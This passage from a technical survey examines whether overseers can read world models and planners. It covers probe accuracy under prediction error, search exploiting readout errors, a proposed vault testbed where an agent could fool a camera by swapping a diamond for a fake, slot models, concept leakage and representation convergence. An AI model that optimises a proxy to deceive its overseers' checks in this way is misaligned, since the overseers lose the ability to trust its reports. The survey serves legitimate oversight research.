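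The experiments tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving a cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-joint arm (Reacher). One version of each model received the true state and another received images, with four training runs for each version and task. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, generated by varied random actions.

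In most conditions, position errors were between 0 and 7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22%, and image-based models did much worse than state-based ones. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it's moving, so the model has to infer the speed from several frames. To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave image-based models the true velocity at the start of each prediction. TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps on CartPole rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3 didn't benefit.

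High reward and accurate prediction often came apart on CartPole:

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

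TD-MPC2 with image input balanced the pole almost as well as the state-based version, although its 30-step predictions were nearly worthless. It learns a policy and value function alongside the model, and these may compensate for poor predictions. LeWM has neither and relies on search through its model. Its 30-step predictions were good, but 30 steps cover less than a second of simulated time, which is shorter than a full swing-up.

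LeWM had trouble with scrambled inputs as well as with velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information, and LeWM solved the task only with one layer or none. The LeJEPA theorem guarantees that LeWM's training objective recovers the underlying variables if they are independent and Gaussian, but a swinging pole violates those assumptions.

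The comparison between model families is less reliable than the one between states and images. LeWM trained on recordings, half of which came from the same kind of random policy as the test set. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on their own experience, so the test probably included more unfamiliar situations for them. LRC also weights each latent coordinate by its variance, whether or not it matters for the task. Still, when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the predicted pole angle, all three image-based models drifted from the real trajectory within 30 steps.

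They present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that an agent that controls its environment well must have an accurate model of it, and don't claim that every world model fails this way. The tasks are simple and deterministic, with at most six state variables. Random, partly hidden or much larger worlds remain untested.

### Why a probe can succeed when the dynamics are wrong

A probe usually reads $z_t$, the encoding of an image the camera has already taken, but a planner's score depends on $\hat z_{t+H}$, which the learned dynamics predict. A probe that is accurate on $z_t$ may not be accurate on $\hat z_{t+H}$.

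Suppose a cart moves at 1 metre per second, and the model encodes its position perfectly but its speed as 0.9 metres per second. A position probe has zero error at the start. After 30 steps of 0.02 seconds, the predicted cart is 6 cm behind the real one. If the task needs an accuracy of 2 cm, the plan fails even though the probe found no error.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show the same thing in a planner with no learned parts. They gave it the true CartPole state, so decoding was perfect by construction, and added noise to the simulator it planned with. Reward and LRC fell together while the probe's $R^2$ stayed at 1. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high, so a low LRC is a reason to investigate a planner but doesn't prove that its plans fail.

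### What search does to errors

Search can make these errors more damaging. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving at Go with up to 100 times as much search time per move as in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per move. Guei and colleagues found that play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse with thousands of simulations, while Go and Gomoku continued to improve. They suggest that accumulated prediction errors eventually harm the search. This is consistent with search exploiting errors, but they didn't trace particular bad moves to particular errors.

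MuZero's tree search averages the values of many predicted states, which gives it some protection from errors in those values. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. A planner that takes the best-scoring plan doesn't get this cancellation. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error averages about $1.5\sigma$ among 10 plans and about $3.2\sigma$ among 1,000. Averaging doesn't reduce a consistent error, though. If a readout classifies every convincing fake as a diamond, averaging over a thousand predicted fakes leaves the error unchanged.

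Search also reaches latent states that match no real position. Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree and found predictions for placing a stone on an occupied point and for playing on after someone had won. The decoded boards were blurry, but MuZero's value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so it had learned to handle some impossible states sensibly. A probe fitted to real positions has not been trained on such states, so its output there is unconstrained.

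For a goal defined through a probe, the error $\varepsilon(a)$ of plan $a$ has two sources. Let $\hat z$ be the predicted outcome, $z$ the encoding of what would really happen, and $h(a)$ the real outcome in human terms. Then

$$\varepsilon(a)=\underbrace{U(g(\hat z))-U(g(z))}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{U(g(z))-U(h(a))}_{\text{readout}}.$$

Better dynamics reduce only the first part.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did run a planner on a goal of this kind, though for a practical reason. LeWM usually scores a plan by its latent distance to a goal image. They instead used a frozen probe to decode the physical state from every predicted latent state, then added up the distances from the target. Planning with the decoded goal earned higher reward than planning with the latent distance, which is encouraging for elicitation without language. But the new score also covered the whole plan instead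 of only its end, so the improvement may not come from the probe. They compared rewards and didn't report whether the probe remained accurate on the plans that search selected.

### Predicting actions from plans

An overseer might get some of the benefit with less work by reading what the agent intends to do. Chung and colleagues compared two agents that plan with a world model (MuZero and Thinker) with two that have no world model (DRC and IMPALA). DRC is the Sokoban agent whose plans researchers have read with probes, while IMPALA doesn't seem to plan. They trained a separate network for each agent to predict its next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five matched.

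The network predicted MuZero's moves correctly 40% of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87% of the time when it also received MuZero's most-visited simulated future. The activations of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement. Running those two agents inside a world model worked even better than reading MuZero's plan, but only when the model was accurate. Chung and colleagues degraded the model in three ways: shrinking its network, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and displaying the player in slightly wrong positions. Action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on running the agents in the degraded model.

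These results make explicit planners look easier to oversee than agents whose plans are hidden in their activations. But actions come with human names, such as "up" and "left", and predicting them doesn't require finding any concept in the latent state. Chung and colleagues' world models also produced pictures of the level, so the plans were already readable. The blue-tile task is closer to ontology identification, and on that task the plans' advantage was inconsistent once the world model became inaccurate.

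### A testbed for recovery, matching and robustness

The parts of a complete test exist, but in separate experiments. A suitable environment would be a small simulated room with a camera, some crates, a diamond, a glass copy of the diamond and a thief. The agent could move objects, cover the lens or swap the diamond for the copy. Its ordinary reward would depend only on moving crates. At every step, the simulator would record whether the real diamond is in the room and whether the camera image appears to show it.

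1. Training. Researchers train a MuZero-type, a Dreamer-type and a LeWM-type model on the same recordings, in several sizes and with several runs of each. The recordings must include swaps, or the models can't learn what swaps do.
2. Recovery. They fit a probe for the real diamond with as many correct labels as it needs. They test it on encoded states and on states predicted 1, 10 and 30 steps ahead, and compare it with probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network. LRC shows how far the predictions themselves can be trusted.
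3. Matching. They fit a new probe with 10, 100 or 1,000 labels, all from episodes in which the real and apparent diamond agree, and test it on swaps. They also edit the latent state along the probe's direction and check whether the model's predictions change as they would if someone removed the diamond in the simulator. Random directions serve as the control.
4. Robustness under search. The probe's output becomes the planner's goal, and the number of candidate plans rises from 10 to 100,000. The researchers execute each winning plan in the simulator and record whether the diamond is still there.

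The last step needs three versions to separate the two sources of error:

| How the planner predicts | How it scores plans | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Probe | Prediction, readout or search |
| Exact simulator, then the encoder | Probe | Readout or search |
| Exact simulator | True diamond variable | Search only |

The clearest sign of failure would be a probe score that rises with more search while the share of plans that actually keep the diamond falls. If this happened only with the learned model, a more accurate model might fix it. If it also happened with the exact simulator, the probe would be tracking something other than the diamond, such as its appearance.

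The environment has to make cheating possible but not too easy. If the agent can't fool the camera, even a bad probe will pass. If every random plan fools it, the third step will expose the problem before search is used. The most informative setting would be one where random plans rarely produce swaps but a large search can find them, because a probe could then look reliable on thousands of ordinary episodes and still fail once a planner optimises the probe's output.

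## Experiments with object-based and other structured latent states

Probing for the diamond would be easier if one part of the latent state represented the diamond and nothing else. LeWorldModel encodes the whole scene in a single vector of 192 numbers, and information about the diamond could be anywhere in it. Engineers can instead divide the latent state in advance, usually into slots, which are small vectors that each represent one object.

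### How slot attention finds objects

Most slot models build on a method from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It needs no labels. An ordinary vision network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per location, and slot attention then groups them:

1. Each slot starts with a random value drawn from one shared distribution.
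2. The network scores every location against every slot, with higher scores for a closer match.
3. A softmax converts each location's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. Each slot takes an average of the locations' features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network updates the slot with the result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, three times in the original experiments.

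If a location scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Since the shares add up to 1, one slot's share of a location can rise only if another's falls, and this pushes the slots towards different objects. During training, a decoder draws each slot separately and combines the drawings, and the whole network learns to reproduce the image. On rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the resulting groups of pixels matched the true objects with a score of 98.8%, where 100% is perfect and 0% is chance. A version with ordinary network layers in place of slot attention scored 60.4%.

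The slots are interchangeable, so "slot 3" has no fixed meaning, and somebody still has to work out which slot contains the diamond, though there are only about seven to choose from. The slot's contents are also an unlabelled vector in which position, colour and shape may be mixed together.

### Predicting how objects interact

A slot-based world model feeds the slots from recent frames and the action to a transformer, which predicts the next slots. Attention between slots allows a block's predicted motion to depend on where a robot's hand is. But a model can predict most frames correctly by continuing each object's current motion, so it may learn little about collisions.

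Nam and colleagues' C-JEPA makes this shortcut harder. During training, it hides some objects' slots in every recent frame except the earliest, which identifies the missing object. The model must infer what the hidden object did from the others, for example from a ball that suddenly changes direction.

Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a dataset of questions about videos of colliding objects. A separate network answered the questions using C-JEPA's predicted slots. Hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions (what would have happened otherwise) from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

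They also tested planning on Push-T, in which a simulated disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The baseline, DINO-WM, plans with features that a pretrained vision network extracts from 196 image patches.

| Planner | Numbers per frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| Slots, DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
| Slots, C-JEPA's predictor without masking | 768 | 76.0% |
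| C-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Slots made the planner much faster but not more successful. C-JEPA needed 673 seconds for 50 attempts, and DINO-WM needed 5,763.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that masking taught C-JEPA about interactions in Push-T. C-JEPA's encoder, VideoSAUR, splits objects across several slots and mixes them with the background. The paper compares VideoSAUR with SlotContrast, which separates the objects cleanly, and varies the number of hidden slots and whether the model receives proprioception (the agent's own reading of its state).

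| Encoder | Proprioception | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model had proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model used proprioception as a shortcut instead of learning from the visible objects. This doesn't explain the CLEVRER result, since those videos contain no robot.

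They also trained world models on successive checkpoints of SlotContrast. Planning success rose with slot quality (a correlation of 0.96) until both levelled off. This suggests that the readability of a latent state and planning performance can improve together. But the later checkpoints also had more training, so cleaner slots may not fully explain the improvement.

In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, slot quality was much less informative about planning. The standard scores depend mostly on the large arm and hardly at all on the small cube. An engineer who relied on these scores could easily miss a badly encoded diamond.

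Slots would also help with goals. The planner in this study compares predicted slots with goal slots one pair at a time:

$$J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat z_k-z_{k,\text{goal}}\|^2.$$

Every slot has equal weight here, but an engineer could set the background slot's weight to zero so that the wallpaper behind the cup has no effect. The engineer would only need to know which slot holds the background.

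### Training on interventions

Hiding a slot changes what the model receives, but the world in the recording stays the same. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, change the world instead. They save the full state of a simulator and start two runs from it. In the first run the agent takes some action $a$, and in the second it takes a reference action $a_\varnothing$, such as doing nothing. Everything else is identical, including the random noise, so the difference between the two encoded futures,

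$$\Delta z=z^{a}-z^{a_\varnothing},$$

is the effect of the action. The model learns to predict this difference as well as the future itself.

One synthetic test had four objects and three irrelevant variables that were correlated with the action during training. The model had to identify which object the action hit first. A version trained to pick as few slots as possible chose an irrelevant variable every time. When Resani and Shi instead trained the model on which slot changed first in the paired runs, it was right 99.95% of the time. The model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters, so accurate prediction is again poor evidence that a model has the right structure.

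The results from images are more modest. Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs of runs from Push-T, and gave a control model the same runs as separate examples. Training on the differences between paired runs lowered the error in predicted latent effects by 28.4%. When they decoded the block's physical movement, the error fell by 13.5% if training and testing both used natural action sequences, but the model trained on the original pairs did 3% worse than the control on new actions that moved the block.

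In CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, the method reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed, but it increased ordinary prediction error by more than 50%. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided that increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects by about 13%. These improvements have not yet produced better plans. Success on Push-T stayed within three percentage points of the original planner's.

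Paired runs seem useful for distinguishing a change in the diamond from a change in the picture, since the simulator can show both outcomes side by side when, for example, covering the lens changes the image but not the diamond. They don't help when a perfect fake replaces the diamond, because Do-JEPA computes $\Delta z$ from encoded images. If one run ends with the fake on the pedestal and the other with the real diamond, the final images are the same and $\Delta z=0$, so the model learns that the swap had no effect. Avoiding this would require another sensor, or later events that expose the fake. The method also needs a simulator that can restore an exact state, so it can't be used with real vaults.

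### Proofs that slots recover objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, prove that slots can recover objects without labels if the world meets two conditions:

- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one object.
- Irreducibility: no object's pixels divide into two groups that carry separate information. Both halves of a cup depend on the cup's position, for example.

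Each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one object if the encoder loses no information, the latent state has exactly as many numbers as the world has variables, and the decoder computes each pixel from a single slot.

The proof depends on the slots having limited space. Suppose a cup and a knife each have three variables, and the model has two slots of three numbers. Because the two halves of each object share information, encoding one half might take two numbers. A slot containing half the cup and half the knife would then need four numbers but have only three, so each slot has to hold one whole object.

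Unlike the LeJEPA theorem, this one allows objects to depend on each other, so a diamond can move with the thief who carries it. However, it requires every combination of object states to be possible.

Real scenes easily break the first condition. Brady and colleagues cite reflections, translucent objects and the borders where one object partly hides another. A vault with a glass display case and a polished floor would have all three. Shadows also cause trouble. In the cube task, SlotContrast put the robot arm and its shadow in the same slot.

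Practical slot models also tend to have more latent dimensions than the theorem allows. In experiments with simple shapes, such models stored information about several objects in one slot, even though the decoder apparently ignored the extra information. So even when a model outlines the cup cleanly, the cup's slot may also contain information about other objects.

A later theorem, in *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the first condition. It allows two objects to affect the same pixel, as when a cylinder reflects in a shiny cube, provided that parts of different objects interact in simpler ways than parts of the same object. The paper measures an interaction's complexity by which derivatives of the image are non-zero. The proof covers interactions up to second order, and the experiments used simple synthetic scenes.

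Mathematics can't determine what people want to count as an object. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) gives the example of a tree, which could be one object or many, with each branch and leaf counted separately. The answer depends partly on the task, but engineers usually fix the number of slots before training.

### Named variables and leakage

Many things people care about, such as consent and honesty, aren't objects. They have no outline in an image, so a slot model won't assign them slots. Consent depends on what people know and what alternatives they have, and honesty is a relation between what someone says and what they believe. If two people sign a contract, a perfect slot model could track both bodies, the pen and the paper without representing whether one person signed under threat.

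Concept bottlenecks can in principle handle such cases, because an engineer chooses and names the variables. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines them as models with two stages. The first stage predicts a set of labelled concepts $\hat c$ from the input, and the second predicts the final answer from $\hat c$ alone. In a planner, one entry of $\hat c$ might be "the diamond is in the room".

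The problem is leakage, in which the named variables carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose the diamond variable is 0.97 for a real diamond and 0.93 for a convincing fake. A person would read both values as "yes", so the variable looks accurate on every label people can supply. The second stage can still use the difference to predict what happens when the thief tries to sell the stone. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the general point that concepts can be accurate and still leak.

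One measure of leakage compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 88%, at least eight points came from other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a leaky concept by hand may make the model's answers worse, because the correction erases the hidden information. So if an overseer sets "the diamond is in the room" to "no", the change may not have the effect that the concept's name suggests.

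Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the extra information hidden in its decimals. But a few yes-or-no variables can't predict the next camera image, so a planner would also need variables that don't correspond to named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts information that bypasses the concepts in this way as another source of leakage. Bypassing the concepts can also make a low leakage score misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs with one training run each, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

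Even a bottleneck with no leakage would not solve the reporter problem, because the direct translator and the human simulator would still fit the same labels. People would also often disagree about the labels for consent.

### World models that people can read in full

A more ambitious idea is to avoid opaque latent states altogether. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to have experts and AI systems write explicit mathematical models of the settings in which an AI would act. People would state safety requirements in the terms of these models, and the AI would have to prove that its plan meets them, with a proof that a separate program could check.

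Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, published an agenda in 2025 for learning such a model instead of writing it. He hopes that searching for a compact, well-organised description of the data would produce a symbolic world model whose parts people recognise. The model would be separate from any agent, so people could study it before an agent used it.

Safeguarded AI and Ruthenis's proposal both began as research plans, and neither came with a readable model of anything as complicated as a furnished room seen through a camera. Safeguarded AI is easier to start because it can begin with narrow settings, such as an electricity grid, where engineers already have good equations. Ruthenis's plan would cover much more, but it depends on people's concepts appearing in the most compact description, an assumption close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

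A model written in readable notation can still use unfamiliar concepts, which is why the ELK report's last strategy failed. A model that experts write themselves would have a "diamond" variable, but someone would still have to connect it to the camera, and a perfect fake could then give the variable the wrong value.

### Whether developers would adopt structured designs

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that, in fields from chess to speech recognition, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods with built-in human knowledge. If planners follow this pattern, the leading developers won't use slots, and research on reading slots will apply only to systems that nobody deploys.

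Object-centric research offers some support for this view. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot methods with general segmentation models, which are trained to outline objects using large sets of annotated images. On crowded synthetic scenes, the best slot method's outlines scored 29.9 out of 100 for overlap with the true objects, while a segmentation model that had never trained on those scenes scored 63.8. The Push-T experiments show the same pattern on a small scale. Once Nazirjonov and colleagues had a better encoder, C-JEPA's masking became unnecessary, and DINO-WM, which has no slots, was nearly as robust to changes in colour.

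The usual reply is that structure saves data, which matters for robots because their experience is expensive to collect. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues report that a MuZero-style planner with slots had a higher average score across eight tasks early in training than other planners, both with and without slots. However, the planner's slot encoder had already trained on images from a random policy, which may explain some of its early lead. Rubinstein and colleagues found a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric methods need less data. Sutton's argument also predicts an early lead for built-in structure, so such a lead doesn't show that it would last.

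Reduced computation is a better argument for slots. A transformer compares every pair of its inputs, which means 38,416 pairs for DINO-WM's 196 patches but only 36 for C-JEPA's six inputs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists this quadratic growth as a weakness of object-centric models, which it would be in a scene with thousands of objects. But a scene with a few objects takes much less computation to predict as slots than as patches, and a planner may simulate hundreds of action sequences before each move. Developers could therefore have a commercial reason to use slots even if success rates don't improve. They would have no such reason to keep the slots free of leakage or to add a variable for consent.

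Researchers may not need developers to adopt slots during training. Rubinstein and colleagues use a segmentation model to cut out each object, then encode it with a general-purpose network. A similar method might work on a planner that has already been trained, using the object outlines to identify which of its patch features belong to the diamond. This would suit a planner like DINO-WM, whose latent state keeps a separate vector for each patch, much better than LeWorldModel, which merges the whole image into a single vector.

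## Comparisons of representations across separately trained models

Outlining objects with a segmentation model helps an overseer with one planner at a time. If separately trained planners learned similar latent states, a match between latent states and human concepts in one planner could carry over to the others, and much of the work could start before anyone knew which planner would become the leading one. Researchers have often tested for this kind of convergence in vision and language models, but rarely in agents.

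### What similarity scores measure

The usual measures give two models the same $n$ inputs and compare what happens inside them.

- Nearest-neighbour overlap: for each input, find the $k$ closest inputs in each model's space. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA): subtract the average from each model's activations and arrange them as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. The score is
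$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$
where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 if the two spaces differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.
- Stitching: feed activations from an early layer of one model through a small adapter into the later layers of another. If the combined model still performs well, the layers are compatible.

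Two representation spaces can give each input the same nearest neighbours and still have very different geometry. Suppose two planners each encode a camera frame as a single number, and we test them on eight frames, two for each of the diamond's four possible locations.

| Diamond's location | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestal | 0, 1 | 20, 21 |
| Drawer | 10, 11 | 0, 1 |
| Robber's bag | 20, 21 | 30, 31 |
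| Street | 30, 31 | 10, 11 |

In both planners, each frame's nearest neighbour is the other frame from the same place, so the overlap at $k=1$ is perfect. With one number per frame, CKA is the squared correlation between the columns, which is almost exactly zero. The difference matters if the goal is a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, because planner A treats the drawer as a smaller failure than the robber's bag and planner B does the reverse.

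CKA can be close to 1 even when one model lacks a variable that the other encodes, if that variable has low variance. Suppose one model encodes nine independent variables with variance 1 and the diamond with variance 0.1, and another encodes the same nine variables but not the diamond. Their CKA is $9/(3\sqrt{9.01})\approx0.999$. CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional ones, according to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023).

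Stitching tests only for information the task needs. If neither planner's task depends on the vase in the hallway, the stitched planner can succeed even though neither half represents the vase. A powerful adapter can also perform much of the computation itself.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence, proposing that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

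Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. They then gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours for each caption overlapped with the vision models' nearest neighbours for the matching image. The overlap reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

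"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models should get closer to the best representation, and neural networks tend to find simple solutions. The paper also proves convergence in an idealised world of discrete events, for certain learners that place two observations close together if they often occur near each other in time. If images and sentences both record every event without losing information, the events co-occur equally often in both, so a learner trained on images and one trained on sentences arrive at the same pattern of similarities.

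The proof does not cover the SmartVault, because a camera that records the same image for a diamond and a perfect fake loses information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models with access to different information can't fully converge. They also expect their argument to fail for systems built for narrow tasks, and note that robotics has not shown the same level of convergence as vision and language.

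### Recalibrations and critiques

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers computed the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. By a rough calculation, independent random vectors with as many dimensions as there are inputs would score about 0.5. Researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, which further raises the scores of deeper models.

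Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing between images and captions many times, repeating the comparison each time, and counting only the similarity that exceeds what shuffled pairs produce. When they applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

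*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Its method connects all the inputs in each model's space with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models share. In the example above, planners A and B share the four links within locations but none of the three links between locations. In real models, the proportion of shared links rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

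Distances agreed less well. When You and colleagues weighted each shared neighbour so that a 10% mismatch in distance cut its contribution to about 0.39, the overall score fell to 39% of its original value. With a more tolerant weighting, it fell to 86%. These figures suggest that distances between shared neighbours often differ by roughly 10 to 20%. A probe might still work despite such differences, but many planners use distance as their cost function. Stricter weighting also made the score rise less steeply with model size.

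More seriously, the original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a set that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million, and the overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates, a vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the set, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the gap. The link between overlap and language ability also levelled off for recent models on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

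"There is a gem on the pedestal" is the coarse kind of concept that seems to converge. "The gem is real" depends on fine details, so these results give little reason to expect it to converge between a language model and a planner. They give more reason to expect convergence between two planners with cameras, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets.

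*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures based on correlation cannot solve the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle about what fixes the content of a mental representation. If a state occurs whenever there is a diamond or a convincing fake, correlation cannot settle whether it represents "diamond" or "diamond or fake". Two planners could both have such a state and get a perfect similarity score. The paper proposes studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. For the vault, this would mean testing situations in which a real diamond and a fake have different consequences.

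### Translation without paired data

Agreement between two spaces is most useful if it lets someone translate one into the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, present vec2vec, which translates text embeddings (vectors that summarise a passage) between models without a single passage that both have encoded. It has three main components:

1. Input adapters map each model's vectors into a shared space, and output adapters map them from there into either model's space.
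2. Discriminator networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. The translator trains to make them indistinguishable.
3. Additional losses require a vector to survive a round trip through the other model's space, and require translation to preserve the similarities between vectors.

Jha and colleagues trained each vec2vec translator on a million short passages per model. They translated a vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates came from the same passage. Accuracy was 82% to 100% in all 20 translation directions among five models. Six of these directions were easy, because copying the vector unchanged scored at least 99%. In the other 14, copying scored about zero, so vec2vec's success there is impressive.

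The translators worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Accuracy in translating from the Granite encoder to the GTE encoder was 95% on the original data and on tweets, but 8% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

These tests translated only between representations of human text, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and type of data. The results therefore don't show that translation would work between a language model and a planner trained on robot footage.

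Planners of the LeWorldModel type present a further obstacle. If two of them had exactly the Gaussian latent states that training pushes them toward, every rotation between their latent spaces would satisfy all of vec2vec's losses, but only one would be correct. The method needs some irregularity in the shape of the data to find the correct rotation.

Overseers can often avoid this problem by giving both planners the same frames and fitting a map between the paired representations. Translation without pairs would matter mainly for planners with different sensors and no common recordings. In either case, translation copies the labels the overseers start with, so if a probe on the first planner responds to fake diamonds as well as real ones, the translated probe will too.

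### Comparisons that include agents

Few studies compare agents or world models that take actions as input. The most direct is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026). They trained versions of DINO-WM, the patch-based planner from the Push-T comparison, in five simulated environments. Each version used a different frozen image encoder but the same predictor design. They measured how closely the neighbours in each predictor's representation space matched those of a reference model that planned well.

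Predictors built on transformer encoders became more similar to the reference in most environments as training went on. Similarity between the encoders doesn't fully explain this, because overlap was usually lower for barely trained predictors than for the encoders, then often rose again with training. Predictors built on ResNet, a convolutional encoder, stayed dissimilar to the reference.

ResNet's poor planning can explain only part of this. In Push-T, the ResNet version succeeded 26% of the time and the reference 90%. But in a maze task, the ResNet version succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the versions with the three larger DINOv2 encoders, and it was still the least similar to the reference. Architecture therefore seems to affect similarity separately from how well the model plans.

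Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together with small adapters and report that several pairs of good models still planned well. Koepke and colleagues cite other work in which models functioned similarly even though their internal representations did not match, so the stitching result is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may appear.

Reinforcement learning research has put stitching to practical use by combining one agent's encoder with another's controller. *R3L* (2024) describes each state by its similarity to a set of reference states, which lets a controller use another agent's encoder without further training. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) estimates a translation between agents that have already finished training. Its stitched agents had trouble in LunarLander, a landing game, where the paper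 suggests that small mismatches between latent spaces caused crashes. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares how different algorithms represent states that are equivalent under some symmetry of the task, and reports that the learning objective also matters.

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained an agent to follow written instructions in a grid world by imitating a scripted program. They then compared its embeddings of 108 instructions with those of large language models. Agreement on each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours was 0.70 to 0.73 for several models, close to the agreement among the language models themselves. But these embeddings represent sentences, not situations. The instructions also combined six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so any system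 that could follow them might well group them in similar ways.

Video models are closer to planners because they learn how scenes change. Gröger and colleagues found that large video encoders shared neighbours with language models. You and colleagues also found shared neighbours, but the distances were less similar. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports that agreement between video and text improves with more frames and captions. However, these encoders don't predict the effects of actions, and the comparisons rely on videos that people chose and described.

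### Why existing agreement may not carry over

None of these studies trains planners from scratch without human text or human-selected images and then looks for the same human concepts in each. The agreement they report between models could have several causes that would be absent in such planners.

Agreement between models can come from shared errors, as it did for Letcher and colleagues' two hill-climbing agents. Shared data makes this more likely, and Li and colleagues trained their predictors on the same recordings in each environment. The gap between transformer and ResNet encoders suggests that shared architecture has a similar effect.

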